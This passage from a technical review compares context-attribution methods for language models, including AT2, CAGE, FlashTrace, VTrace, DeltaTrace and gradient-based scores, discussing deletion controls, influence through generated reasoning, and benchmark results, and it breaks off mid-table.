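| TracLLM with Shapley, $K=5$ | 960 | 219 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Context length probing by block | 128 | 65 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Using two designs together can reveal how passages interact. For example, if a passage has no effect when deleted but supports the answer on its own, the document probably contains the same evidence elsewhere.

### Learning to read attention from deletions

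All these methods start again with each new document. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead use deletions to train a reusable method called AT2. It scores passage $i$ as

$$A_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_i^{(\ell,h)},$$

where $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention that the response's tokens give the passage, on average, in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. Training chooses one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ per head so that the scores predict the effects of removing random sets of tokens.

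Training on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each takes about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the program has to recompute the attention weights. Including training, this method uses less compute than running 32 subsets per document after about 2,000 documents of similar length.

AT2 uses only direct attention from the response to the passage, so it may miss information that reached the response through tokens in between. In a hybrid model, the recurrent layers also have no attention weights for AT2 to use. An auditor would need to check AT2's predictions against actual deletions before relying on it for such a model.

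### What a deletion changes besides the evidence

Deleting a block moves all the later text to earlier positions, closer to the text before the gap. It can also change what the remaining words mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about John, one about Charlie, and one that begins with "He". Deleting the middle sentence makes "He" refer to John. In a contract, a deletion can similarly change what a phrase such as "the above date" refers to.

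Replacing a passage with filler of the same length preserves the positions of the other tokens, but a long run of padding or mask tokens may be unlike anything in the model's training data. AT2's training instead blocks attention to the removed tokens, which preserves positions without adding filler. But each head then spreads its attention over the remaining tokens, and blocking attention isn't possible in recurrent layers, which have none.

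*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* keeps the position and averages over the words that could have filled it:

$$p(y\mid C_{-i})=\sum_w p(w\mid C_{-i})\,p(y\mid C_{i\to w}).$$

$C_{-i}$ is the prompt with token $i$ unknown, and $C_{i\to w}$ is the prompt with word $w$ in place of token $i$. The model's own probabilities determine how plausible each word is given the text on both sides. Computing the full sum takes one pass for every word in the vocabulary, for each token scored.

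The formula also shows why single tokens rarely score high in redundant prose. If the surrounding text makes the original word 95 per cent likely, the average is at least 95 per cent of the response's original probability. The token's score, a difference in log-probability, is then at most about 0.05, however important the sentence is.

Results depend on the size of the unit deleted. Deleting a sentence can have a large effect even if deleting any one of its words does not, and deleting a block can reveal the effect of a repeated date if the block contains both copies. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used words instead of sentences, their linear model predicted the effects of deletions less well. They suggest this is because responses depend on more words than sentences, and words depend more strongly on one another. Repeating a test with shifted block boundaries would show whether the result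 depends on where the text was divided.

What a model learned in training can act as another copy of the evidence. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts and compared attribution scores before and after. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell. Across the four methods tested, the agreement between the old and new rankings was 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

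Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful. That seems too harsh when the scores measure finite effects and the model no longer depends on the passage, but a low score is still poor evidence that the passage fails to support the answer.

### Control edits

The measured effect of deleting text can be exact and still have little to do with the text's meaning. In the logistic map, shifting the starting value by $10^{-8}$ changed the output more than shifting it by 0.1 did. If a language model also amplifies small differences, changes in spacing, position or wording could affect the output as much as losing evidence does. This problem can be harder to notice than an exploding gradient, which may predict a change too large to be possible. A measured effect always stays within the output's range, so it looks plausible.

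In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of cases. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, the model changed its answer in 14.1 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, so the first figure alone is not evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender.

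A fair comparison needs control edits of similar size. Jaca and colleagues perturbed embeddings instead of words to control the size of the change. For text, Yang and colleagues had a language model write paraphrases that changed about the same fraction of tokens as the targeted edit, then tested whether the targeted edit changed the output more than the paraphrases did. When they applied this to an earlier study of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about six at an uncorrected 5 per cent threshold. The same procedure did detect a gender effect in predicting occupations from biographies, so it doesn't rule out every effect.

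Significance tests still need such controls. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares the distributions of responses before and after an edit and reports an effect size and a p-value, but with enough samples even a trivial shift becomes significant. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) notes that conventional tests often find a significant change after an edit that preserves a question's meaning. It proposes a null hypothesis that includes a set of such edits, so that a change counts only if it goes beyond what they produce.

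The natural control for block deletion is to delete irrelevant blocks of the same length from similar positions. If a block chosen in advance is irrelevant, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having a larger effect than all of 19 such controls. A block picked out by a search needs a stricter test. If deleting an irrelevant block typically shifts the log-probability by 0.3 in either direction, the largest of 128 such shifts will be about 0.8. The auditor should therefore test the top-ranked block again with a different edit, such as changing only the payment date in the clause, and compare the result with a paraphrase that keeps the date.

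## Influence that passes through generated text

A prompt token can influence the end of a long response by two routes. The model can read the token directly when it writes the final answer, through attention or a recurrent memory. The token can also change an early word in the response, and the model then reads that word at every later step. Most of the methods covered so far score a stored response, so they hold the early word fixed and don't measure the second route.

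### A chosen token blocks the gradient

Suppose a contract contains a clause that sets a payment term of 30 days. The model first writes a sentence of reasoning $r$ and then an answer $a$. Given the prompt $C$, the probability of the answer is

$$P(a\mid C)=\sum_r P(r\mid C)\,P(a\mid C,r).$$

Deleting the clause can change both factors, as in this invented example:

| Probability that | With the clause | Without it |
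|---|---|---|
| the model writes "the term is 30 days" | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| it answers "1 March" after that sentence | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| it answers "1 March" after any other sentence | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| it answers "1 March" overall | 0.887 | 0.234 |

The answer's probability drops from 0.98 to 0.97 when an auditor keeps the stored sentence and scores only the answer, but it falls by 65 percentage points when the model writes a new response instead.

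Scoring the whole stored response helps only partly. Its log-probability falls by about 1.5, nearly all of it from the sentence, so the auditor learns that the sentence depended on the clause. But this doesn't show what answers the other possible sentences would have led to. If they had also led to "1 March" with a probability of 0.98, the fall would still be 1.5, but the clause would hardly have affected the answer.

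A gradient can't capture influence that passes through generated text. In greedy decoding, the model picks the token with the highest logit. A tiny change to the prompt doesn't change this token unless two logits are tied for highest, so the derivative of the chosen token's embedding is zero everywhere except at ties, where it doesn't exist. The same is true of random sampling if we hold the random draw fixed.

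The continuous feedback loop that Jones studied shows how the gradient disappears. The loop feeds back the average embedding of the predicted next token, and its derivative is

$$DF=\frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\,J .$$

$J$ is the network's Jacobian, $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the predicted probabilities, and the temperature $T$ divides the logits before the softmax. For two candidate tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, $\Sigma_p/T$ is proportional to $p(1-p)/T$. If their logits differ by 1, this factor falls from 0.20 at $T=1$ to 0.0005 at $T=0.1$. If the logits are equal, it rises from 0.25 to 2.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the loop approaches greedy decoding, and the derivative goes to zero except near ties, where it grows without limit.

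The probabilities do vary smoothly with the prompt, so an average over many responses has a useful gradient. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response $y$ gives the answer under study and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\nabla\,\mathbb E[g(y)]=\mathbb E\big[g(y)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid C)\big].$$

An auditor could generate many responses, compute the gradient of each one's log-probability, and average these gradients, weighting each by $g$. This average includes influence that passes through generated text, but it is noisy when responses are long and still measures only local sensitivity.

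A written token therefore works much like the stored bit in "When a small gradient hides a real influence".

Xie and Alanwar's bound on stacks of recurrent, Mamba-type layers holds only for a fixed text. During generation, the top layer's output determines the bottom layer's next input, so the bound doesn't cover text the model generates.

### Identical text, then a sudden split

Jaca and colleagues made tiny changes to embeddings in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and tracked their effect on the text it generated by greedy decoding. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the original and perturbed runs first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their hidden vectors sometimes shrank. Then the model chose a different token in one run, and the two runs separated quickly until the distance levelled off.

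Exponential curves, which one would use for a chaotic system, generally fit the distance poorly. The measure recorded instead was the first-divergence time, the number of generated tokens before the two texts differ.

A sudden split can happen even if the hidden difference never grows. Suppose the nudge shifts the gap between the two highest logits by an average of 0.01, in either direction, at every step. If the gap is below 0.1 at one step in 100, the nudge changes the chosen token about once in 2,000 steps. A nudge a tenth as large would change it about once in 20,000 steps. If the difference instead grew by about 1% per token, making the nudge ten times smaller would delay the split by only about 230 tokens. Comparing how long nudges of very different sizes take to cause a split could therefore show whether the difference grows.

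Jaca and colleagues also limited each position's attention to a window of the most recent tokens. The texts split almost at once with very small windows, never with medium-sized ones, and later with large ones. The medium-sized windows are the most informative, because in a model with 28 layers and a window of $w$ tokens, a difference can travel at most $28(w-1)$ positions without changing a token. If the texts are still identical after that, they stay identical. While the texts are identical, the difference must therefore be in the model's internal vectors. The test supports the paper's conclusion that attention carries the difference forward, but it doesn't show that the difference grows on the way.

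In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) reviews about 200 papers and states that the growth exponent of generation "has not been measured for language models". Farid also lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones. Both statements can be true because researchers have seen texts separate but have not found a reliable rate. A rate is also harder to define for text generation than for an ordinary dynamical system, since the context grows with every token and never returns to an earlier state.

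Jones measured positive exponents in the continuous loop. In one set of chaotic runs, the median was 0.30 per step, which means a difference doubles about every 2.3 steps. But in that loop the prompt is fixed, only one vector changes, and no discrete choice interrupts the growth, so an auditor shouldn't apply this rate to generated text.

Generated text can also make a model less sensitive to small changes in its prompt. When GPT-2 fell into a repetition loop, Farid measured the smallest logit gap in each cycle between a repeated token and the highest-scoring alternative. The median gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 3.63 in the twentieth. A small change to the prompt could stop such a loop in an early cycle but have no effect in a later one.

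Two responses can also differ in wording and reach the same conclusion. Jaca and colleagues' example prompts ask for long essays, such as a review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel, so differences in the text are weak evidence that an answer changed. Jones tested answers directly by changing only how the computer grouped requests into batches. On 256 school mathematics problems, this changed 10 to 22 per cent of the answers that three reasoning models gave with ordinary sampled reasoning. All 132 changes occurred on problems where at least one run hit a length limit, and none of the 477 answers changed where both runs finished within the limits. Raising the limit may not remove the problem, because 17 per cent of one model's sampled answers still changed in an exploratory rerun with a higher limit.

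### Reasoning tokens absorb the credit

A related problem is that when an auditor attributes the final answer in a stored response to everything before it, most of the credit may go to the reasoning just above the answer. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* by applying AttnLRP to Qwen3-8B on questions that required several facts from a long text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the credit rose from about 80 per cent to over 90.

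Pan and colleagues then excluded the reasoning tokens, ranked only the prompt tokens, and measured what share of the tokens known to contain the evidence were in the top tenth. Reasoning reduced this share from 26 per cent to below 10. A random ranking would put 10 per cent there on average, so with reasoning, the prompt tokens' scores were of no use for finding the evidence.

The credit that goes to the reasoning isn't necessarily wrong. The model may well have copied its answer from its own last sentence. The mistake is to treat the prompt's direct share as its whole contribution, as a chain of three nodes shows. Let $p$ be the strength of a prompt passage, $r$ the support for a reasoning step and $a$ the support for the answer, with

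$$r=0.5\,p+0.5\,k,\qquad a=0.1\,p+0.9\,r .$$

Here $k$ stands for what the model learned in training. With $p=k=1$, both $r$ and $a$ equal 1. The passage contributes 0.1 to the answer directly and $0.9\times0.5=0.45$ through the reasoning step, for a total of 0.55. An attribution that stops at the reasoning step gives the passage only 0.1.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, introduce a method called CAGE to recover the indirect part. For each generated sentence, CAGE uses an existing attribution method to score all the earlier text, including earlier generated sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and scales each sentence's incoming scores to add up to 1. These scores form a matrix $A$, and the total influence over all paths is

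$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

The series ends after finitely many terms because influence only runs forwards in the text. For the three-node chain, with the nodes in the order $p,r,a$,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0.1&0.9&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&0.9&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Credit to the prompt passage | Direct | Through the reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
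| Reasoning held fixed | 0.10 | not counted | 0.10 |
| CAGE | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Actual contribution | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

CAGE overstates the passage's contribution because the graph has no node for what the model learned in training. Scaling the incoming scores to 1 gives the passage all the credit for the reasoning step, although half of that step came from $k$. The prompt as a whole always receives 100 per cent of the credit, even if the model would have given the same answer without it, so CAGE's scores can divide credit within the prompt but don't measure how much the prompt mattered.

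The normalisation also prevents the scores from exploding. If each of ten reasoning steps doubled any change in the step before it, the slopes would multiply to 1,024, but CAGE would give 1. This stability comes from the normalisation, so it is not evidence that the model's reasoning is stable.

Setting negative scores to zero also discards positive influence that results from two negative effects. For example, a clause might make the model less likely to write "no deadline applies", a sentence that would have led it away from the correct answer. CAGE ignores this contribution to the correct answer. Walker and Ewetz chose to zero negative scores because these made the sums unstable, and they report that dropping either constraint made the attributions worse.

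In one of Walker and Ewetz's examples, a model had to list three of five facts. CAGE credited the fact the model listed first with influencing the two it listed later. Walker and Ewetz take this as a sign that the model kept track of used facts to avoid repeating them. That is plausible, but the graph would pass credit back to the first fact whenever the first listed sentence received any credit for the later ones, whatever the reason.

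### Tracing thousands of reasoning tokens

CAGE needs a separate attribution for every generated sentence or token. FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, handles a whole span at once. If a source contributes the vector $z$ to an internal vector $y$, FlashTrace scores the contribution as

$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-z\rVert_1\big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute coordinates. For a span $S$ it first adds up the target vectors and the contributions to them. In one attention head, source $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij}v_j$ to target $i$, so

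$$\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j=v_j\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{ij}.$$

FlashTrace adds up the attention weights, which are single numbers, and processes the long vector $v_j$ once instead of once per target. For a span of 5,000 tokens, it took under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes.

Summing the target vectors can hide a source's contribution. Suppose a span contains the vectors $(3,0)$ and $(-3,1)$, and a source adds $(1,0)$ to the first and nothing to the second. The source's score for the first vector alone is 1. But the two vectors sum to $(0,1)$, so its score for the span is 0.

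To trace credit back through the reasoning, FlashTrace first attributes the answer. It then makes the reasoning tokens the new target, each weighted by the credit it has just received. If $w^{(k)}$ is the credit that reaches the prompt in pass $k$, and $\rho_k$ is the share that stays in the reasoning, the final scores are

$$w=w^{(0)}+\rho_0\,w^{(1)}+\rho_0\rho_1\,w^{(2)}+\dots$$

Pan and colleagues stop after $w^{(1)}$ because they found one extra pass sufficient. But if the reasoning absorbs 90 per cent of the credit on each pass, two passes return only $0.1+0.9\times0.1=0.19$ of it to the prompt, and returning 90 per cent would take 22 passes. The ranking may still be right if the missing credit would have gone to the same tokens. They caution that the score measures how much of a token's representation reaches the target and is not a direct causal effect. Since FlashTrace keeps the attention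 weights fixed, a token gets no credit for changing where a head attends.

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which stopping early matters. The paper introduces VTrace for models that read both images and text. One question depended on an officer's cap, and direct attribution ranked the relevant image patch 164th of 176. Following the strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd, because many weak paths carried the evidence.

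VTrace computes this sum as

$$R=\gamma W+\gamma^2W^2+\dots=(I-\gamma W)^{-1}-I,$$

where $W$ contains the direct scores between tokens, scaled so that the largest is 1, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer paths. Unlike CAGE, it doesn't scale each token's incoming scores to add up to 1, so the number of paths can inflate the result. If $\gamma W$ were 0.01 for every pair of tokens, the total for two tokens at distance $d$ would be $0.01\times1.01^{\,d-1}$. That is 0.01 for neighbours and 207 for tokens 1,000 positions apart. The attribution method would then amplify distant tokens about 20,000-fold, whatever the model did. Real scores are far less even, but an auditor should check whether the ranking survives a change in $\gamma$.

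### Regenerating the response

CAGE, FlashTrace and VTrace trace influence within a response the model has already written. Their results can suggest that a clause led to a reasoning step and that the step led to the answer. Testing whether the model would have reached the same answer without the clause requires deleting the clause and regenerating the response many times.

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses both kinds of measurement. It records how much the stored response's log-probability drops after removing the top-ranked passages, and compares the original response with a new one using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. One new response is weak evidence, because the text might have changed anyway. A general similarity score may also barely change when "1 March" becomes "1 April". For an audit, it's better to extract the date from each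 response and compare how often each date occurs with and without the passages.

Even a correct count needs careful reading. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example in which a model calculated how long workers would need to finish a puzzle. Removing one part of the prompt at a time and sampling five new answers gave these results:

| Part removed | New answers | Share that changed |
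|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Request to convert the units | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 5 of 5 |
| Instruction to report a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 of 5 |

Without the size and speeds, the model had nothing to calculate, so it defaulted to small numbers and usually gave the original answer by coincidence. The total effect on the answer was therefore small, even though the model could no longer have reached it by the same calculation. With only five samples, seeing no changes is also consistent with a true rate of change as high as 45 per cent.

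Strong models create a similar difficulty. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that a strong model may evaluate a logical expression correctly after resampling from any step of its reasoning. Every step then appears unnecessary, even though the model used the steps it wrote. The paper also notes that the divergence between answer distributions, which *Thought Anchors* uses, does not show whether a step moved the model towards the correct answer or away from it.

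Resampling a reasoning sentence is also uninformative if the new sentence means the same as the old one. Macar and colleagues therefore use only replacements that differ enough in meaning. They count how many times they must intervene before an idea stops reappearing, then measure the effect of its absence from the whole reasoning text. Deleting a prompt clause also requires checking that its content is absent from the reasoning, because the model may restate it from another clause or from memory.

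The main obstacle is computation. As *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) notes, scoring a fixed response avoids generating text one token at a time. Suppose an auditor tests 128 blocks by generating 100 responses of 5,000 tokens with each block removed, and another 100 from the full prompt. The model must generate about 65 million tokens, whereas scoring one stored response takes 129 passes. If the answer occurs about half the time, the estimated difference between two prompts is still uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way with 100 responses per prompt. Reducing this to 5 points takes about 770 responses per prompt.

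It's more practical to shortlist a few passages with a method that needs less compute, then regenerate responses only for those. Testing three passages to within 5 points takes about 3,100 responses, including those from the full prompt. The ranking may be more reliable for the top passages than for the rest. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), integrated gradients correlated less strongly with the effects of ablating tokens when every token was included, probably because most scores were so small that noise dominated them. A passage with a low score could still have changed an early word, so the auditor should also regenerate responses without a few low-ranked passages.

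## What direct comparisons of the methods show

Researchers compare attribution methods mainly with two kinds of test. A deletion test removes tokens in order of attribution score and checks how quickly the model's support for a stored response falls. A planted-evidence test places known decisive text in a long input and checks whether the highest-scoring tokens include it. Small choices in either procedure can change how the methods rank. Nearly all the inputs in published comparisons are short.

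### How the scores work

RISE is the area under a deletion curve. In the version that Pan and colleagues released, a program replaces the top-ranked 5 per cent of the prompt tokens with a filler token, rescores the response, and continues until it has replaced everything after 20 steps. It rescales the response's log-probability so that the full prompt scores 1 and the fully masked prompt scores 0. If $s_k$ is the rescaled score after $k$ steps, the area is

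$$\text{RISE}=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{s_{k-1}+s_k}{2}.$$

Lower RISE values are better. If masking the first 5 per cent of the text removes all support, RISE is 0.025, while a straight-line decline gives 0.5. The program holds the curve at its lowest value so far. If the score drops to 0.2 and then recovers to 0.7 as more text is masked, the curve stays at 0.2, so one accidental dip improves the result for every later step.

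MAS also takes the sizes of the attribution scores into account. Let $r_k$ be the share of the positive attribution that still lies on unmasked tokens. MAS is the area under $s_k+|s_k-r_k|$, again scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a method ranks the decisive tokens first but gives every token almost the same score. Its RISE is 0.025, but its MAS is about 0.5, because the response loses all support while 95 per cent of the attribution remains. (The formula that Pan and colleagues print uses the share already removed, which would penalise a perfect match. Liang and colleagues describe the calculation with the remaining share.)

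AOPC uses only the top of the ranking. Liu and colleagues zero the embeddings of the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens and record the changes $\Delta_5$, $\Delta_{10}$ and $\Delta_{20}$ in the log-probability of the correct next token. Their trapezoidal formula works out as

$$\text{AOPC}=0.025\,\Delta_5+0.075\,\Delta_{10}+0.05\,\Delta_{20},$$

so a more negative value is better.

In a planted-evidence test, recall is the share of known evidence tokens that rank within a fixed budget, usually the top 10 per cent of the input. With that budget, a random ranking would score 10 per cent on average. Even a perfect ranking may score well below 100 per cent, because there can be more evidence tokens than the budget allows. For example, if a 1,024-token input contains eight planted sentences of 20 tokens each, there are 160 evidence tokens but the budget is 102, so the highest possible recall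 is about 64 per cent.

### DeltaTrace against six other methods

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released with FlashTrace. Most come from RULER, a benchmark of synthetic tasks for long inputs. Its retrieval tasks scatter numbers, each labelled with a key, among unrelated essays. The model has to find the numbers for 2, 4 or 8 keys, or several numbers for one key. In variable tracking, it has to follow a chain of assignments such as $X_2=X_1$ scattered through filler text. The other examples are mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts.

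The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-8B. IFR (Information Flow Routes) tracks how much each vector contributes to later ones, and ReAGent replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from another model. The variable-tracking column averages four tasks with budgets of 10, 10, 20 and 30 per cent, so a random ranking would score 17.5.

| Method | Recall, variable tracking (%) | Recall, 2 keys (%) | Recall, 8 keys (%) | RISE, 8 keys | RISE, mathematics |
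|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 30.0 | 39.1 | 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.380 |
| ReAGent | 29.8 | 24.4 | 0.5 | 0.487 | 0.388 |
| Context length probing | 31.9 | 39.9 | 0.8 | 0.510 | 0.362 |
| IFR | 79.4 | 47.1 | 1.2 | 0.371 | 0.354 |
| AttnLRP | 79.0 | 21.5 | 7.6 | 0.377 | 0.368 |
| FlashTrace | 76.6 | 46.3 | 7.7 | 0.352 | 0.349 |
| DeltaTrace | 87.8 | 67.2 | 13.6 | 0.429 | 0.232 |

DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE on 10 of the 13 tasks, the lowest MAS on 11, and the highest recall on all ten retrieval and variable-tracking tasks. But with eight queried keys, its recall of 13.6 per cent was barely above chance, and every other method was below chance. The limited budget explains only part of this. A recall of 1 per cent means that a method consistently ranked some other text above the planted sentences. A likely candidate is the question, which names all eight keys and could affect every answer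 if masked. Ranking it first would be reasonable, but only the planted sentences count as evidence in this test.

FlashTrace beat DeltaTrace on RISE in all three tasks with several keys: 0.068 against 0.072 for two keys, 0.113 against 0.145 for four, and 0.352 against 0.429 for eight. IFR and AttnLRP also beat DeltaTrace on RISE with eight keys. DeltaTrace also lost on MAS with four and eight keys. On HotpotQA, where a method succeeds only if it selects every supporting fact within 30 per cent of the text, AttnLRP scored 87.5 per cent and DeltaTrace 85.4 per cent, a difference of one example out of 48.

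On the tasks with several keys, DeltaTrace found the most planted evidence, but masking its top-ranked tokens lowered the response's score more slowly than masking FlashTrace's. This could also be because FlashTrace ranks the question's tokens higher, so the question is masked sooner. Liang and colleagues don't test that explanation. The result still shows that a method that scores well on one of these kinds of test won't necessarily score well on the other.

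The same study also tested Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model that combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. On this model, DeltaTrace averaged 89.4 per cent recall in variable tracking, against 75.5 for FlashTrace, and had lower RISE on 9 of 13 tasks and lower MAS on 12. It did worse on RISE in the three tasks with several keys and in the longest variable-tracking task, and on MAS in the task with eight keys. This is evidence that finite-change propagation works in a model with recurrent layers, but the study compared DeltaTrace only with FlashTrace. It is also unclear how much of the information passed through the recurrent memory, because the attention layers could have carried it directly.

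### A change of protocol reverses a ranking

AttnLRP's recall in variable tracking is 79 per cent in Liang and colleagues' study but only about 20 per cent in Pan and colleagues' own. The model and the released examples are the same. Larger budgets explain part of the difference for the longer chains, but the two shortest tasks use 10 per cent in both studies:

| Task, with a 10% budget | Method | Recall in Pan and colleagues (%) | Recall in Liang and colleagues (%) |
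|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, 3 chains | AttnLRP | 21.2 | 83.4 |
| | IFR | 13.6 | 81.2 |
| | FlashTrace | 69.8 | 72.4 |
| 4 steps, 1 chain | AttnLRP | 22.9 | 70.5 |
| | IFR | 25.3 | 70.1 |
| | FlashTrace | 75.5 | 68.3 |

Liang and colleagues rank only tokens in the body of the passage, which probably accounts for most of the change. If AttnLRP gives its highest scores to the instructions or the question, removing those from the ranking moves the planted assignments up. FlashTrace's large lead in its own study therefore depended on which tokens were ranked. An auditor who excludes the instructions from the ranking would learn more from the later figures.

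A method can have high recall without being able to tell relevant evidence from similar but irrelevant text. Three of the four variable-tracking tasks contain only one chain, so a method could do well on them by highlighting anything that looks like an assignment, without detecting which assignments the model followed. The task with three parallel chains is harder to pass this way, so DeltaTrace's 93.8 per cent recall there is its most convincing result in variable tracking.

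Planted evidence also marks the text the model should use, which may differ from the text it did use. The retrieval tasks are fairly safe from this problem, because Pan and colleagues kept only examples that the model answered correctly, and a model is very unlikely to guess an arbitrary number. But the test counts every word of the planted sentence, including stock words such as "The special magic number for", so a faithful method may lose recall by ranking those words low. In HotpotQA, the model may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the evidence, and a faithful method would then fail the test.

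### Which output the methods explain

Perturbation's poor RISE scores are surprising, because a deletion test should suit a method based on deletion. The reason may be that the method and the test score different text. For the other methods, Pan and colleagues attribute only the final answer and hold the model's written reasoning fixed, but their deletion test measures the probability of the reasoning and the answer together.

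When the reasoning is held fixed, masking a clause may hardly change the answer's probability, as in the earlier payment-term example. Perturbation then gives every clause a score close to zero and ranks them mostly by noise, although the deletion test also counts the fall in the reasoning's probability. A fairer version of perturbation would score the whole response under each mask. Neither study reports one, so their results are weak evidence against deletion methods in general.

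DeltaTrace explains the whole response, so it has no such mismatch in the deletion test. This may account for part of its lead on mathematics problems, where most of the response is reasoning and all six competitors had RISE scores between 0.349 and 0.388. DeltaTrace also masks tokens by replacing them with the same end-of-sequence token that the test uses, so its scores add up to exactly the drop in log-probability from the start of the curve to its end. The test therefore partly checks whether DeltaTrace meets its own definition of influence, although this doesn't make its ranking wrong.

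The mismatch hurts some methods more than others. Pan and colleagues tested FlashTrace with different numbers of passes through the reasoning on MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions. RISE was 0.127 when FlashTrace attributed only the answer, 0.128 with one extra pass and 0.133 with three. MAS was 0.209, 0.205 and 0.209. The scores barely changed, although they write that the first extra pass significantly improves faithfulness. Either tracing through the reasoning adds little on these questions, or the deletion test is not sensitive enough to detect what it adds.

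Narrowing the target further, to only the last token of the response, had a much larger effect. On HotpotQA, it raised FlashTrace's RISE from 0.033 to 0.214 and cut its recall from 38 to 16 per cent. The increase in RISE is larger than the original gap between FlashTrace and AttnLRP, whose RISE on the same task was 0.155.

Neither study gives a result for plain gradients or integrated gradients, so the benchmark can't show whether DeltaTrace improves on the gradient methods it was designed to replace. Pan and colleagues tried integrated gradients, but it ran out of memory on most samples, even with 400 GB across five GPUs. It ran out because their implementation attributes each output token separately. Differentiating the summed log-probability of the response instead would take one backward pass for each point on the path.

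### Plain gradients against integrated gradients

Liu and colleagues tested plain gradients in six models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a story excerpt, and 1,000 German sentences with English translations. Semantic Scope is the norm of the gradient of the correct token's logit. Two variants don't require the correct token. Fisher Scope takes the gradient along the direction in the final hidden vector that most changes the predicted distribution. Temperature Scope takes the gradient of the final hidden vector's length, which controls how confident the prediction is.

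The best of the three gradient scores significantly beat the better of integrated gradients and gradient × input in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive. Some wins were small. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, the AOPC was −1.32 for Fisher Scope and −1.28 for gradient × input, compared with −0.26 for random removal. The researchers also picked the best score on each side using the same passages as the significance test, which slightly favours the gradient scores because there were three to choose from and only two on the other side.

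The gradient norm of the correct token alone did better than integrated gradients in 7 of the 12 combinations, including all four for LLaMA, but integrated gradients did better in all four for Qwen. On these short texts, averaging over a path therefore did not reliably improve on a single gradient. Liu and colleagues used an unsigned version of integrated gradients, and the usual signed sum might have done better or worse.

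Integrated gradients clearly won one combination, translation with Gemma-3 4B, where its AOPC was −1.34 and Fisher Scope's was −1.20. The test replaced deleted embeddings with zeros, which were also the baseline for integrated gradients. Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a padding token in place of the zeros:

| Gemma-3 4B, translation | Zeros | Padding token |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.18 | −0.14 |
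| Integrated gradients | −1.34 | −0.42 |
| Gradient × input | −1.17 | −0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.06 | −0.42 |
| Temperature Scope | −0.99 | −0.48 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.20 | −0.46 |

With padding instead of zeros, integrated gradients lost its lead, and Temperature Scope went from last among the five methods to first. Integrated gradients' win with zeros can't be fully explained by its sharing a baseline with the test, because it lost most of the other tests that used zeros. But the change in ranking shows that a deletion result may depend on how the experimenter represents a missing token.

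In Gemma-3 1B, switching the filler from zeroed embeddings to padding nearly erased the differences between methods. On LAMBADA, their AOPC values ranged from −0.69 to −1.67 with zeros, but only from −0.80 to −0.81 with padding. The scores with zeros may have reflected how the model handles unusual input more than which words it relied on. An auditor who plans to replace passages with neutral text should test methods with that replacement.

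### HETA's results on long-range agreement

Pramanik and colleagues report by far the largest margin of these studies. Their long-range agreement task inserts distracting sentences between related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". They use two measures, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which perturb each token's embedding according to its attribution score. Soft-NC perturbs high-scoring tokens most, and a larger change in the output gives a better result. Soft-NS perturbs those tokens least, and a smaller change is better.

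| Long-range agreement, Soft-NC | GPT-J 6B | Phi-3 Medium | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 1.95 | 0.13 | 1.20 |
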